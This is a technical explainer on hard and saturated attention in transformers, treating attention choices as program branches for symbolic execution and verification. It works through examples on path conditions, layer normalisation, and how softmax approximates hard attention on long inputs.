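# Hard and Saturated Attention as a Discrete Branch Structure in Transformers

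## Attention, hard attention and program branches

Hard attention and saturated attention are simplified versions of attention, the operation that carries information between positions in a text inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Standard attention blends information from every position within reach, while hard attention copies from a single position and saturated attention averages over the positions that tie for best. Theorists adopted both because a discrete choice is easier to reason about than a blend. Discreteness also matters for formal verification, which tries to prove that a program behaves correctly on all inputs. Some of its main techniques split a program into paths, one for each way its if-statements can turn out, and analyze each path separately, but standard attention has no obvious place to make that split.

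### A transformer in brief

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and from then on it keeps one vector per position. In the original design, it also adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence.

A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has two parts. The attention heads, usually several side by side, bring in information from other positions. A small feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to the vector already there, so every position carries a running sum from the bottom of the stack to the top, which researchers call the residual stream. In the "pre-norm" arrangement, one of two that Strobl, Merrill and colleagues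 (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, describe, a layer turns the sequence of vectors $X$ into $X''$ like this:

$$X' = X + \mathcal{A}(N_1(X)), \qquad X'' = X' + \mathcal{F}(N_2(X'))$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is attention, $\mathcal{F}$ is the MLP, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are layer normalisations. A layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales the result with learned constants. This keeps the numbers in a manageable range.

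Most language models that generate text are decoders, in which each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions.

### Softmax attention, worked by hand

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The attention score of position $j$ for position $i$ is the query of $i$ times the key of $j$ (a dot product), usually divided by the square root of the key's length $d$. A high score means a good match. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

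$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose the fourth position in a text has the scores 3, 1, 1 and 0 for the four positions visible to it. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 26.52. Dividing each by the sum gives the weights 0.757, 0.102, 0.102 and 0.038. If the values were the single numbers 8, 4, 0 and 0, the output would be 0.757 × 8 + 0.102 × 4, or about 6.47. The first position gets most of the weight, but the others still bring the output well below 8. Since an exponential is never zero, the support of a softmax head (the positions that receive non-zero weight) includes every visible position, unless a computer rounds the smallest weights down to zero.

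### Hard and saturated attention

Let $M$ be the set of positions with the highest score in the row. Hard attention gives weight 1 to one member of $M$ and 0 to every other position. If $M$ has several members, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost. Saturated attention gives weight $1/|M|$ to each of the $|M|$ members of $M$ and 0 to every other position.

The row 3, 1, 1, 0 has a single maximum, so both versions give the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and the output is exactly 8. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) uses the scores 3, 7, 4, 7, which have a tie for the maximum. Leftmost-hard attention gives the weights (0, 1, 0, 0), rightmost-hard attention gives (0, 0, 0, 1), and saturated attention gives (0, ½, 0, ½). With the values 8, 4, 0 and 0 from before, the outputs are 4, 0 and 2, so the treatment of ties can change the output.

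Softmax is connected to these idealisations through a temperature $T$, a positive number that divides all scores before the exponential. Write $m$ for the highest score. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^{m/T}$ gives

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{-(m - s_j)/T}}{|M| + \sum_{l \notin M} e^{-(m - s_l)/T}}$$

As $T$ goes to zero, the exponential shrinks to zero for positions outside $M$, where $m - s_j$ is positive, and stays at 1 for positions in $M$, where the difference is zero. In the limit, each tied position gets weight $1/|M|$ and all others get zero, which is saturated attention.

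| Weights | Scores 3, 1, 1, 0 | Scores 3, 7, 4, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.757, 0.102, 0.102, 0.038 | 0.009, 0.484, 0.024, 0.484 |
| Softmax, T = 0.5 | 0.962, 0.018, 0.018, 0.002 | 0.000, 0.499, 0.001, 0.499 |
| Softmax, T = 0.25 | 0.999, 0.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.500, 0.000, 0.500 |
| Saturated | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, 0, ½ |
| Hard, leftmost | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

The weights settle faster when the score gap, the difference between the highest score and the next distinct score below it, is larger. The gap is 2 in the first row and 3 in the second. With a gap of 0.01, the top two positions would still have almost equal weight even at $T = 0.25$.

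Attention in an ordinary transformer has no adjustable temperature, but scaling the weights has the same effect. Doubling the length of every query and key vector multiplies every score by four, which is equivalent to dividing $T$ by four. In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) therefore treat saturated attention as the limit of a network whose weights grow without bound.

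Lowering the temperature never turns a tie into a single choice, because equal scores stay equal at every temperature. Ties must therefore be broken before taking the limit if the result is to be hard attention. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) does this by subtracting $j/N$ from the score of position $j$, so that the leftmost of any tied positions scores highest. $N$ is large enough that the subtraction never reorders scores that already differed. With no ties left, hard and saturated attention coincide.

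Papers use inconsistent names for these kinds of attention. "Saturated", "average-hard" and "averaging hard" attention all share weight among tied positions, while "unique hard" and "leftmost-hard" attention pick one position. Plain "hard attention" has meant either, as Strobl and colleagues document, so understanding a theorem about "hard-attention transformers" requires checking how the paper handles ties. Below, "hard" means one position and "saturated" means shared ties. In older computer-vision papers, "hard attention" means that the model draws one location at random, with the attention weights as probabilities. Two runs on the same image can then select different locations, so the selection, unlike the outcome of an if-statement, is not a function of the input.

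### Program paths and path conditions

Here is a program in three lines:

```
d = x - y
if d > 0: return d
else:     return 0
```

An ordinary test with x = 5 and y = 2 returns 3 and checks only that input. Symbolic execution, which King (1976) described in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, runs the program on symbols instead of numbers. After the first line, `d` holds the expression x − y. Both outcomes are possible at the if-statement, so the analysis forks and follows each. Each path has a path condition, which is the set of constraints an input must satisfy for the program to follow that path. The set starts empty, and each fork adds one constraint. Here, the path that returns x − y has the condition x − y > 0, and the path that returns 0 has the condition x − y ≤ 0.

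Suppose that x is never above 5 and y is never negative, and we want to check the assertion that the program never returns more than 5. On the first path, a counterexample would need x − y > 5, which is impossible when x ≤ 5 and y ≥ 0. On the second path, the result is 0. These two checks prove the assertion for infinitely many inputs. In practice, a constraint solver does the checking and, if the assertion can fail, produces an input that makes it fail. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, report that the method revealed nearly 30% of the bugs that Microsoft found by file fuzzing (feeding programs malformed files) during the development of Windows 7.

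King also pointed out that such a case split is trustworthy because no input can satisfy the conditions of two completed paths, and every completed path has at least one real input that follows it. Two paths can't share an input because they split at some fork, where one added a constraint and the other added its negation.

One bottleneck is the number of paths, which usually grows exponentially with the number of branches and can be infinite in a program with a loop. Many branches can only go one way once the earlier constraints are in place, which reduces the problem somewhat. The review article *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing* cites experiments on medium-sized applications in which often fewer than 20% of the branches that depended on the symbolic input could go both ways. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of security applications, still lists path explosion among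 the core difficulties. The other bottleneck is the solvers, which handle linear constraints well but often fail on non-linear ones, such as those that multiply two unknowns.

A common compromise is to run the program on one concrete input, record the path it takes, and analyse only that path and its neighbours. This gives up full coverage, but the recorded path always provides a starting point.

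### ReLU units as if-statements

The three-line program computes max(0, x − y), which is a small piece of a neural network. The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, long a standard choice inside MLPs. Many current language models use smoother variants, which have no exact switch point. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) observed in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* that a typical network has no branching as written, but that each ReLU translates directly into an if-statement. The whole network becomes a long program with one branch per unit. A path through that program is an activation pattern, which records which units are on (positive output) and which are off (zero output) for a given input.

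When the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the network computes a single affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. This is because a unit that is on passes its input through unchanged, a unit that is off outputs zero, and the layers in between only form weighted sums and add constants. The input to each unit is also affine, so the condition that a unit is on or off is a linear inequality. The path condition combines these inequalities for all the units, and the inputs that satisfy it form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides.

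Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units each. In one activation pattern, the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. The units of the first layer receive x, y and −y, so this pattern requires x > 0 and y > 0, and the layer outputs x, y and 0. The units of the second layer receive y − x, y and 0, so the pattern also requires y > x. The final layer subtracts the second unit from the first and adds the third, which gives (y − x) − y + 0 = −x. The network therefore computes −x throughout the region where x > 0 and y > x. Across the line y = x, the first unit of the second layer is off and the output is −y.

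Six units could produce up to 64 patterns, but only seven occur in this network. Although networks typically have far fewer paths than the worst case allows, Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is intractable, under standard assumptions, even with one hidden layer. For ReLU networks without constant terms, Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) show in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that at almost every setting of the weights, any small enough change leaves the set of patterns unchanged.

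Such a path can be used to search for small input changes that cause a misclassification. Gopinath and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits, ran it on an image of a 3, and recorded the activation pattern. They then let only one or two pixels vary at a time and used a solver to look for values that would keep the pattern but change the label. The solver found a pixel that, when made black, caused the network to classify the 3 as an 8. They report that even a single free variable could be hard for the solver to handle.

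*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) converts a ReLU network into a structure like a decision tree that covers all the network's paths, with linear tests at the forks and affine functions at the leaves. With two networks in this form, one can decide whether they ever differ by more than a chosen amount, and see exactly where. However, the structure can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

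### Attention as a branch

A ReLU unit switches a quantity on or off, while an attention head determines where information comes from, which is closer to a lookup or a conditional copy in a program. Under hard attention, a head with $n$ visible positions has $n$ possible outcomes at each query position. Under saturated attention it has up to $2^n - 1$, since any non-empty set of positions might tie. We call the record of these outcomes, for every head and query position on one input, the selection pattern. It is the counterpart of the activation pattern, and its path condition would consist of comparisons between attention scores. The similarity to programs goes further in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror attention and per-position layers.

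Little verification research has pursued this, and Bollig remarks that work on verifying transformers is still sparse. It is unclear whether fixing the selection pattern leaves something as simple as an affine function, because attention scores multiply two input-dependent quantities and layer normalisation divides by another. It is also unclear whether trained models select positions sharply enough for a selection pattern to describe them. In 2021 Merrill and colleagues judged RoBERTa and T5, two pretrained language models of the time, to be approximately saturated. Those models are several generations old, and in theory every softmax head still gives some weight to every position it can attend to.

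## What fixing the attention choices does to a transformer

A transformer with hard attention, ReLU MLPs and no layer normalisation becomes a single affine function once its discrete choices are fixed, just as a ReLU network does. Hao and colleagues study exactly this kind of transformer. The main difference from a ReLU network is that the path conditions become quadratic. The derivation, worked example and pattern counts below are calculated directly from the definitions, and any result taken from a paper is attributed to it by name.

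### From fixed choices to an affine function

We treat the input embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as vectors of free real variables, as in symbolic execution. We run the model on one input, record the selection pattern and the state of every ReLU, and hold both fixed while the embeddings vary.

Write $p(i)$ for the position that a head selects at position $i$. The head takes the vector at $p(i)$, multiplies it by a constant matrix $W$ (its value matrix combined with its output matrix), and adds the result to the residual stream:

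$$x_i' = x_i + W x_{p(i)}$$

The attention scores determine which vector the head copies, but they don't appear in this formula, so it is affine even though computing the scores multiplies queries by keys. Each additional head in the same layer adds another term of the same kind. A saturated head adds the average of the vectors at a fixed set of positions, which is also affine.

The MLP comes next. Let $D_i$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on at position $i$ and a 0 for every unit that is off. With learned constants $R$, $b$, $U$ and $c$, the MLP computes

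$$x_i'' = x_i' + U D_i (R x_i' + b) + c$$

This is affine too. The next layer applies the same two operations to vectors that are already affine functions of the embeddings, and an affine function of an affine function is affine. By induction, the output of the whole network is

$$y = B_0 + B_1 x_1 + \dots + B_n x_n$$

where the constants $B_0, \dots, B_n$ depend on the recorded choices and the weights, but not on the embeddings.

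These coefficients show how strongly each input affects the output on that path. Gopinath and colleagues used them to rank the 784 pixels of their digit images. The pixel that turned the 3 into an 8 ranked 21st, while a scan from the top-left corner took 346 attempts to reach it. With hard attention, many of the coefficients are zero. In each layer, a position draws on itself and one other position per head, so after $L$ layers of $H$ heads the final vector depends on at most $(H+1)^L$ embeddings. With two layers of one head each, the limit is four embeddings, regardless of the text's length.

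The affine function is only valid for inputs that lead to the recorded choices, so the path condition has to list what those choices require. Each ReLU contributes a linear inequality, as before. For a head to prefer position $j$ to position $l$ when it computes the output at position $i$, the embeddings must satisfy

$$x_i^\top A x_j \ge x_i^\top A x_l, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad x_i^\top A (x_j - x_l) \ge 0$$

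where $A$ combines the query and key matrices. This inequality multiplies one unknown vector by another, so it is quadratic. In deeper layers the scores compare intermediate vectors instead of embeddings, but on a fixed path those vectors are affine in the embeddings, and the product of two affine functions is again quadratic. The degree stays at two however deep the network is.

### A worked example

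A small example has one hard attention head, three positions, and a vector of two numbers $(a_i, c_i)$ at each position. The head's query and key at each position are both $a_i$, so the scores at position 3 are $a_3a_1$, $a_3a_2$ and $a_3^2$. The head selects the position with the highest score, or the leftmost of these if there is a tie, and adds that position's $c$ to $c_3$. The output is the ReLU of this sum.

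The head has three choices at the last position and the ReLU has two states, which gives six paths:

| Selected position | Attention conditions | ReLU condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a_3a_1 \ge a_3a_2$ and $a_3a_1 \ge a_3^2$ | $c_3 + c_1 > 0$ | $c_3 + c_1$ |
| 1 | the same | $c_3 + c_1 \le 0$ | 0 |
| 2 | $a_3a_2 > a_3a_1$ and $a_3a_2 \ge a_3^2$ | $c_3 + c_2 > 0$ | $c_3 + c_2$ |
| 2 | the same | $c_3 + c_2 \le 0$ | 0 |
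| 3 | $a_3^2 > a_3a_1$ and $a_3^2 > a_3a_2$ | $2c_3 > 0$ | $2c_3$ |
| 3 | the same | $2c_3 \le 0$ | 0 |

Now take the vectors (2, 5), (−3, −4) and (1, 1). The scores are 2, −3 and 1, so the head selects position 1 and the output is 1 + 5 = 6. If $a_3$ varies and everything else stays the same, the model moves through four intervals:

| Value of $a_3$ | Selected position | Output |
|---|---|---|
| below −3 | 3 | 2 |
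| from −3 to just below 0 | 2 | 0 (ReLU off) |
| from 0 to 2 | 1 | 6 |
| above 2 | 3 | 2 |

Two features of this table have no counterpart in ReLU networks. The model selects position 3 in two separate intervals, whereas the inputs that share a ReLU activation pattern always form one convex region. The output also jumps from 6 to 2 as $a_3$ passes 2. A ReLU network is continuous, so its affine pieces agree where they meet, but a hard head switches from copying one vector to copying another. Near a boundary, an arbitrarily small change to an embedding can therefore change the output substantially.

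### Why quadratic conditions are harder

Linear conditions are convenient because a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can be solved efficiently even with many variables. A single ReLU path leads to a linear program, but a single hard-attention path generally doesn't, because the inputs that satisfy a quadratic condition can form a curved or disconnected region.

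The conditions do become linear if the keys stay fixed and only the query varies. In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) show that a hard head then divides the space of queries into convex cells with flat walls, one for each key that can win. The cells form a power diagram, which assigns each point $q$ to the site $k_j$ with the smallest value of $\|q - k_j\|^2 - w_j$, where $w_j$ is the site's weight. Here $w_j = \|k_j\|^2$, so the value simplifies to $\|q\|^2 - 2\,q \cdot k_j$, which is smallest for the key with the highest score. Some keys have no cell. If the keys in the example are fixed at 2, −3 and 1, position 1 wins for every positive query and position 2 for every negative one, so position 3 never wins outright. It could win in the example only because its key grew along with its query. Su and Liu note that the inequalities are generally quadratic when queries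 and keys both depend on the input, as they do in a real model.

In the worked example, splitting further on the sign of $a_3$ would also restore linearity. If $a_3$ is positive, the condition $a_3a_1 \ge a_3a_2$ reduces to $a_1 \ge a_2$, and if it is negative, the inequality reverses. This works because the query is a single number. Real heads have queries with dozens of entries, so a score is a sum of dozens of products, and no finite number of such splits makes the conditions linear. The conditions are still easy to solve along a straight line through the input space, because each then involves only one unknown. The quadratic formula gives the exact points where a path begins and ends, such as −3, 0 and 2 above.

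Verifiers usually replace products with linear bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes two planes that each bound the saddle surface $z = xy$ from above. When $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, the planes are $x - y + 1$ and $-x + y + 1$. At $x = 1$, $y = -1$, the true product is −1. The second plane also gives −1, but the first gives 3. At the origin, where the product is 0, both give 1. Using the lower plane at every point is more precise, but the number of planes to track then grows exponentially through the network, so Liu and colleagues express the choice between planes as a ReLU and apply existing linear bounds for ReLUs. The bounds are sound but loose, which causes false alarms. In a path-by-path analysis, a solver that relied on them might fail to rule out a path that no input can follow.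 Softmax is not the only source of the difficulty. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, replaced it with a piecewise linear alternative and still needed quadratic constraints.

### Counting selection patterns

Under a causal mask, position $i$ can attend to $i$ positions, so a hard head has $i$ possible outcomes at that position and a saturated head has $2^i - 1$. Multiplying over all positions gives $1 \times 2 \times \dots \times n = n!$ selection patterns for the hard head, or 24 for $n = 4$. The saturated head has $1 \times 3 \times 7 \times 15 = 315$ patterns for $n = 4$.

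The choices of different heads and layers multiply as well. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, the counts rise to the power $HL$:

| Model | Hard attention | Saturated attention |
|---|---|---|
| One head, 4 positions | 24 | 315 |
| One head, 8 positions | 40,320 | about 20 billion |
| Two layers of two heads, 4 positions | 331,776 | about 9.8 billion |

These upper limits cover only the attention choices, and ReLU states multiply them. If only the final position's output matters, the last layer contributes $n$ choices per hard head instead of $n!$.

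The number of paths that inputs actually follow can be much smaller. Su and Liu count the affine regions when a single query vector varies and the context keys stay fixed. For a network without layer normalisation, and with fewer heads per layer than the vectors have entries, they prove that the maximum grows in proportion to $n^{HL}$ as the text gets longer. For two layers of two heads on four positions, $n^{HL}$ is 256. They also warn against counting every possible ranking of the scores at one position. There are $n!$ rankings of $n$ scores, but reordering the losers does not change the winner. (The $n!$ above is a different quantity, the number of ways to combine winners across $n$ query positions.)

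In a language model, the number of possible inputs also limits how many selection patterns can occur, because each string of tokens follows exactly one path. A vocabulary of 10 tokens allows 10,000 strings of length 4, so at most 10,000 of the 331,776 patterns in the table, or about 3%, can occur. A hard-attention model with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, would have about $10^{945}$ selection patterns on ten tokens, but only about $10^{47}$ possible inputs.

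So exploring all patterns is infeasible, and for very short inputs over small vocabularies it is simpler to run the model on every string. Path analysis saves work only when many inputs share a path. Checking one path is more manageable, since confirming which of $i$ scores is largest takes only $i - 1$ comparisons. On ten tokens, the GPT-2-sized model would need 6,480 attention comparisons per path.

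### Ties

In the worked example, scores tie for the maximum only when $a_3$ is exactly −3, 0 or 2. A saturated head would give different outputs at those points. At $a_3 = 2$, for instance, it would average the values 5 and 1 and output 4, between the 6 on one side and the 2 on the other. If the embeddings vary continuously, a random input has probability zero of landing on such a point. For a typical head on four positions, the 291 patterns that saturated attention adds to the 24 of hard attention therefore take up no volume in the input space.

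That reasoning fails if two scores are equal by construction. A head whose queries are all zero gives every position a score of zero, so all visible positions tie on every input. The head then averages uniformly over them, so it has one outcome at each position and adds no branches. Merrill and colleagues define a weaker form of saturated attention in which every head is either hard or uniform, and this form is enough to show that saturated transformers can do things that hard-attention ones can't. In such a model, the count returns to $n!$ for each hard head and is 1 for each uniform head.

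Discrete tokens also produce exact ties. If a word occurs twice and the model has no positional encoding, both occurrences have the same key in the first layer and always get the same score. Such ties are common enough that the tie-breaking rule affects what a model can compute. According to *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), hard-attention transformers without positional encodings are strictly less expressive if they can only break ties to the left.

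On the other hand, discrete inputs make ties easier to remove. The tie-breaking subtraction of Hao and colleagues works because there are finitely many strings of a given length, and so finitely many scores. The subtracted amounts can therefore be smaller than the smallest difference between unequal scores. Continuous inputs have no smallest difference, so the subtraction would change the choice for some of them.

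### Layer normalisation

Real transformers normalise their vectors, so the derivation does not hold for them. Ignoring the learned constants and the tiny number that prevents division by zero, doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, while negating the vector flips the sign of every entry. No affine function does both. An affine function that takes the same value at $x$ and $2x$ is constant along the whole line through $x$ and the origin, so it must also take that value at $-x$.

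In layer normalisation, subtracting the mean is linear, but dividing by the standard deviation is not. The standard deviation is the square root of a quadratic expression in the inputs, so after the first normalisation the vectors on each path are no longer affine, or even polynomial, functions of the inputs. Solvers can still handle this by adding a variable for each standard deviation and a polynomial equation that defines it. This keeps the problem decidable in principle, whereas Bollig lists decidability as an open question for formulas with exponentials.

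One response is to leave the division out. Su and Liu exclude normalisation from their region counts, and Liao and colleagues use a version that subtracts the mean without dividing. Another is to freeze the standard deviation at the value recorded on one input, as interpretability researchers often do. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this can introduce in GPT-2 Small. With the final normalisation frozen, they estimated each attention head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token, then compared the estimates with the effect of removing the head's output. The average error was about half the size of the true effect.

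The same researchers also removed normalisation from trained models altogether. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average in one normalisation step at a time and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. Replacing all the standard deviations at once ruined the model. The gradual method worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered test set, prediction loss (lower is better) was 0.03 to 0.1 higher than for the best version with normalisation.

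This suggests that normalisation is a removable obstacle, at least in models of that generation. However, on unfiltered text the largest modified model had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although their median losses were close. Baroni and colleagues attribute the difference to a very small number of sequences. Such rare failures may be tolerable in interpretability research, but they are exactly what verification is concerned with. The modified models also keep softmax attention.

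### Softmax and approximate paths

A softmax head has no switch points. Its weights are ratios of exponentials, which are analytic functions, and an analytic function that is affine on any small region is affine everywhere. A softmax head therefore has no affine pieces to serve as paths, unless it is affine on its entire input space, as a uniform head is. In the worked example with $a_3 = 1$, softmax gives the three positions weights of 0.727, 0.005 and 0.268, and the output is 4.89 instead of 6. All six input numbers influence that output, while only $c_1$ and $c_3$ do on the hard path.

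An analyst can still split the input range of a smooth function into pieces and bound the function on each one. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) does this for smooth activation functions and for the products in attention. A ReLU has an obvious place to split, at zero, but these functions don't, so the method has to choose the splitting points by optimisation. The analysis imposes these pieces on the function, which is still curved within each one.

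A model with nearly discrete attention would offer something in between, a path with an error bound. If all scores in the example were ten times larger, the softmax output would be 5.9998, and treating the head as a copy of position 1 would be almost exact. Su and Liu prove that, for fixed keys and values, the error of a softmax head shrinks exponentially as the score gap grows. The highest-scoring position is the same at every temperature, so one can read a selection pattern off a softmax model without changing the model.

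A proof using this would have to require the selected score in each attention condition to exceed the others by some margin $\delta$, not just be at least as high. In a deep network, the margin also has to allow for errors from earlier layers, because a slightly wrong vector in layer 1 shifts the scores in layer 2. If every score can shift by up to $\eta$, a recorded choice is guaranteed to hold only if the selected score exceeds every other score by more than $2\eta$.

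Unlike the path conditions in ordinary symbolic execution, the stricter conditions also don't cover every input. An input whose top two scores are within $\delta$ of each other would satisfy none of them. A proof about all inputs would need another method for these cases, such as the looser bounds that verifiers already use for softmax.

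## How close softmax can come to hard attention

The error from treating a softmax head as a hard head depends on the score gap and the number of positions the head attends over. A gap that makes a head nearly hard on a short text can leave much of its weight spread over other positions on a long one, so the margin in an approximate path condition has to grow with the length of the input.

### Weight that leaks from the top position

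Suppose that one of $n$ visible positions has the highest score $m$, and that every other score is lower by at least $g$. Let $S$ be the sum of $e^{-(m - s_j)}$ over the losing positions. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives the top position a weight of $1/(1+S)$ and leaves $S/(1+S)$ for the others. This second amount is the leakage. Each of the $n-1$ terms in $S$ is at most $e^{-g}$, and $S/(1+S)$ rises with $S$, so

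$$\text{leakage} \le \frac{(n-1)e^{-g}}{1 + (n-1)e^{-g}}$$

The two sides are equal when all the losing scores are exactly $g$ below the top. Solving for $g$ shows that a gap of $\ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ is enough to keep the leakage to a fraction $\varepsilon$:

| Positions | Gap for leakage of 1/3 | Gap for 1% | Gap for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
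| 100,000 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 18.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 18.4 | 20.7 |

Each tenfold increase in length adds only about 2.3 to the required gap, but the gap does not automatically grow with length. A head with a gap of 11.5 leaks at most 1% of its attention weight over 1,000 positions but can leak 50% over 100,000. The error in the head's output is at most the leakage times the largest difference between two values.

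The bound is pessimistic if most of the losing scores are far below the top. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) considers scores that fall by at least $g$ with every step away from the winning position. The leakage is then at most $2e^{-g}$ at any length, so $g = 5.3$ keeps it to 1%. However, the scores need a very large range. If the winner is at one end of a 1,000-token text, the score at the other end has to be more than 5,000 lower.

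### Why attention disperses on long inputs

A similar calculation gives a lower bound on the leakage. Let the spread $D$ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores. No losing score is more than $D$ below the top, so the leakage is at least the expression above with $D$ in place of $g$. If $D$ stays below a fixed limit as $n$ grows, this lower bound approaches 100%.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that $D$ has such a limit in ordinary transformers. A vocabulary is finite, so all the input vectors fit inside a closed, bounded region. Continuous per-position layers map one such region to another, and attention only averages vectors, which can't take them outside the region that the values span. None of these regions depends on the length of the text, so neither does the limit on the scores. Every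 softmax head that can attend to the whole text must therefore disperse, meaning that each weight shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. The theorem doesn't cover heads that only see a fixed window, or models whose position encodings grow without limit.

Dispersion eventually causes mistakes. Suppose a model with one attention head has to report the largest number in a list of 1s with a single 9. If the list is long enough, the weight on the 9 becomes too small for the computer's arithmetic to register. The output is then the same as for a list of 1s alone, so the model must get one of the two lists wrong.

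How soon this happens depends on the spread. The researchers measured it in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of code. It ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads and averaged 5.69. By the formula above, a head with the average spread that attends to 4,000 positions can give any one position at most about 7% of its weight, while a head with the largest spread could give one position up to 99.8%.

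They also trained a single softmax head on a task that calls for hard selection. Each item in a set has a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten labels, and the model has to name the label of the item with the highest priority. The training sets had 5 to 16 items. The table gives the accuracy on larger sets, with and without a remedy that the researchers propose:

| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
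|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| With adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

At 16,384 items the model scores little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Dispersion is probably not the only cause, because the head also has to distinguish between closer priorities as the number of items grows. The two highest of $n$ random priorities differ by $1/(n+1)$ on average, which is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384.

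The remedy, adaptive temperature, first computes the ordinary weights and measures their entropy, which is high when the weight is spread out. It then lowers the temperature according to the entropy and computes the weights again. On large sets the wrong item sometimes has the highest score, and setting the temperature to zero, though simpler, would give that item all the weight. The gains on this task are under four percentage points. Gemma 2B did better on nearly all of thirty classic algorithms when the researchers fine-tuned it with adaptive temperature. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

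### What softmax needs to simulate hard attention

Yang, Chiang and colleagues ask what softmax needs to imitate hard attention at every input length. They start from Hahn's 2020 proof that, in certain softmax transformers, changing one earlier token changes the final output by at most a constant divided by the input length $n$. Under hard attention, the same change can affect the output just as much at any length. Hahn's limit applies to models that use the same weights at every length, have bounded position encodings, and have Lipschitz-continuous per-position layers, which never magnify a difference by more than a fixed factor.

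A faithful imitation must therefore drop one of these conditions, or accept that its "yes" and "no" outputs get closer together as the input grows. These are the options:

| What gives way | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The temperature falls as the input grows | At $1/n$, every hard-attention transformer whose only position information comes from masking, and a broad class of counting tasks that saturated attention can do. At a lower temperature that depends on the score gap, any saturated-attention transformer |
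| Position encodings grow with the input | The same hard-attention transformers with entries of size $n$, and the same counting tasks with entries up to $n^3$ |
| The model rounds its intermediate results | Any saturated-attention transformer, but the network has to grow with the input |
| Normalisation can magnify differences without limit | Particular constructions, such as comparing two nearly equal numbers |
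| The decision margin shrinks | Particular tasks, such as parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) |

When the gap $g$ is constant, multiplying the scores by $\ln n$ is enough, so the temperature need not be as low as $1/n$. This scaling turns $e^{-g}$ into $n^{-g}$, so the leakage is below $n^{1-g}$, which shrinks with length for any gap above 1. Chiang and Cholak found in experiments that logarithmic scaling can improve length generalisation, as did Nakanishi.

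Hard attention needs a larger scaling factor because it has to break ties. Suppose a head must find the most recent comma in a text of 100 tokens, and gives each comma a score of 1 and every other token 0, so that all the commas tie. The tie-breaking method of Hao and colleagues, which here adds $j/200$ to the score of position $j$, gives the latest comma the highest score, but the scores of two adjacent commas differ by only 0.005. Multiplying every score by 600 raises that difference to 3, which keeps the leakage to about 5% even if every token is a comma. The factor here is $6n$, so it has to grow in proportion to the length. The final length isn't known while a decoder is still generating text, so for decoders Yang, Chiang and colleagues use a temperature of $1/i^2$ at position $i$.

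*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) uses rounding instead. The proof scales up the scores until the softmax weights differ from the saturated ones by less than the model's precision, so rounding makes them identical. But the required precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and an MLP that does the rounding must grow too. Rounding to $p$ bits is a step function with $2^p$ steps, each needing its own linear piece, while a ReLU network with $\ell$ layers of $m$ units has at most $(2m)^\ell$ pieces.

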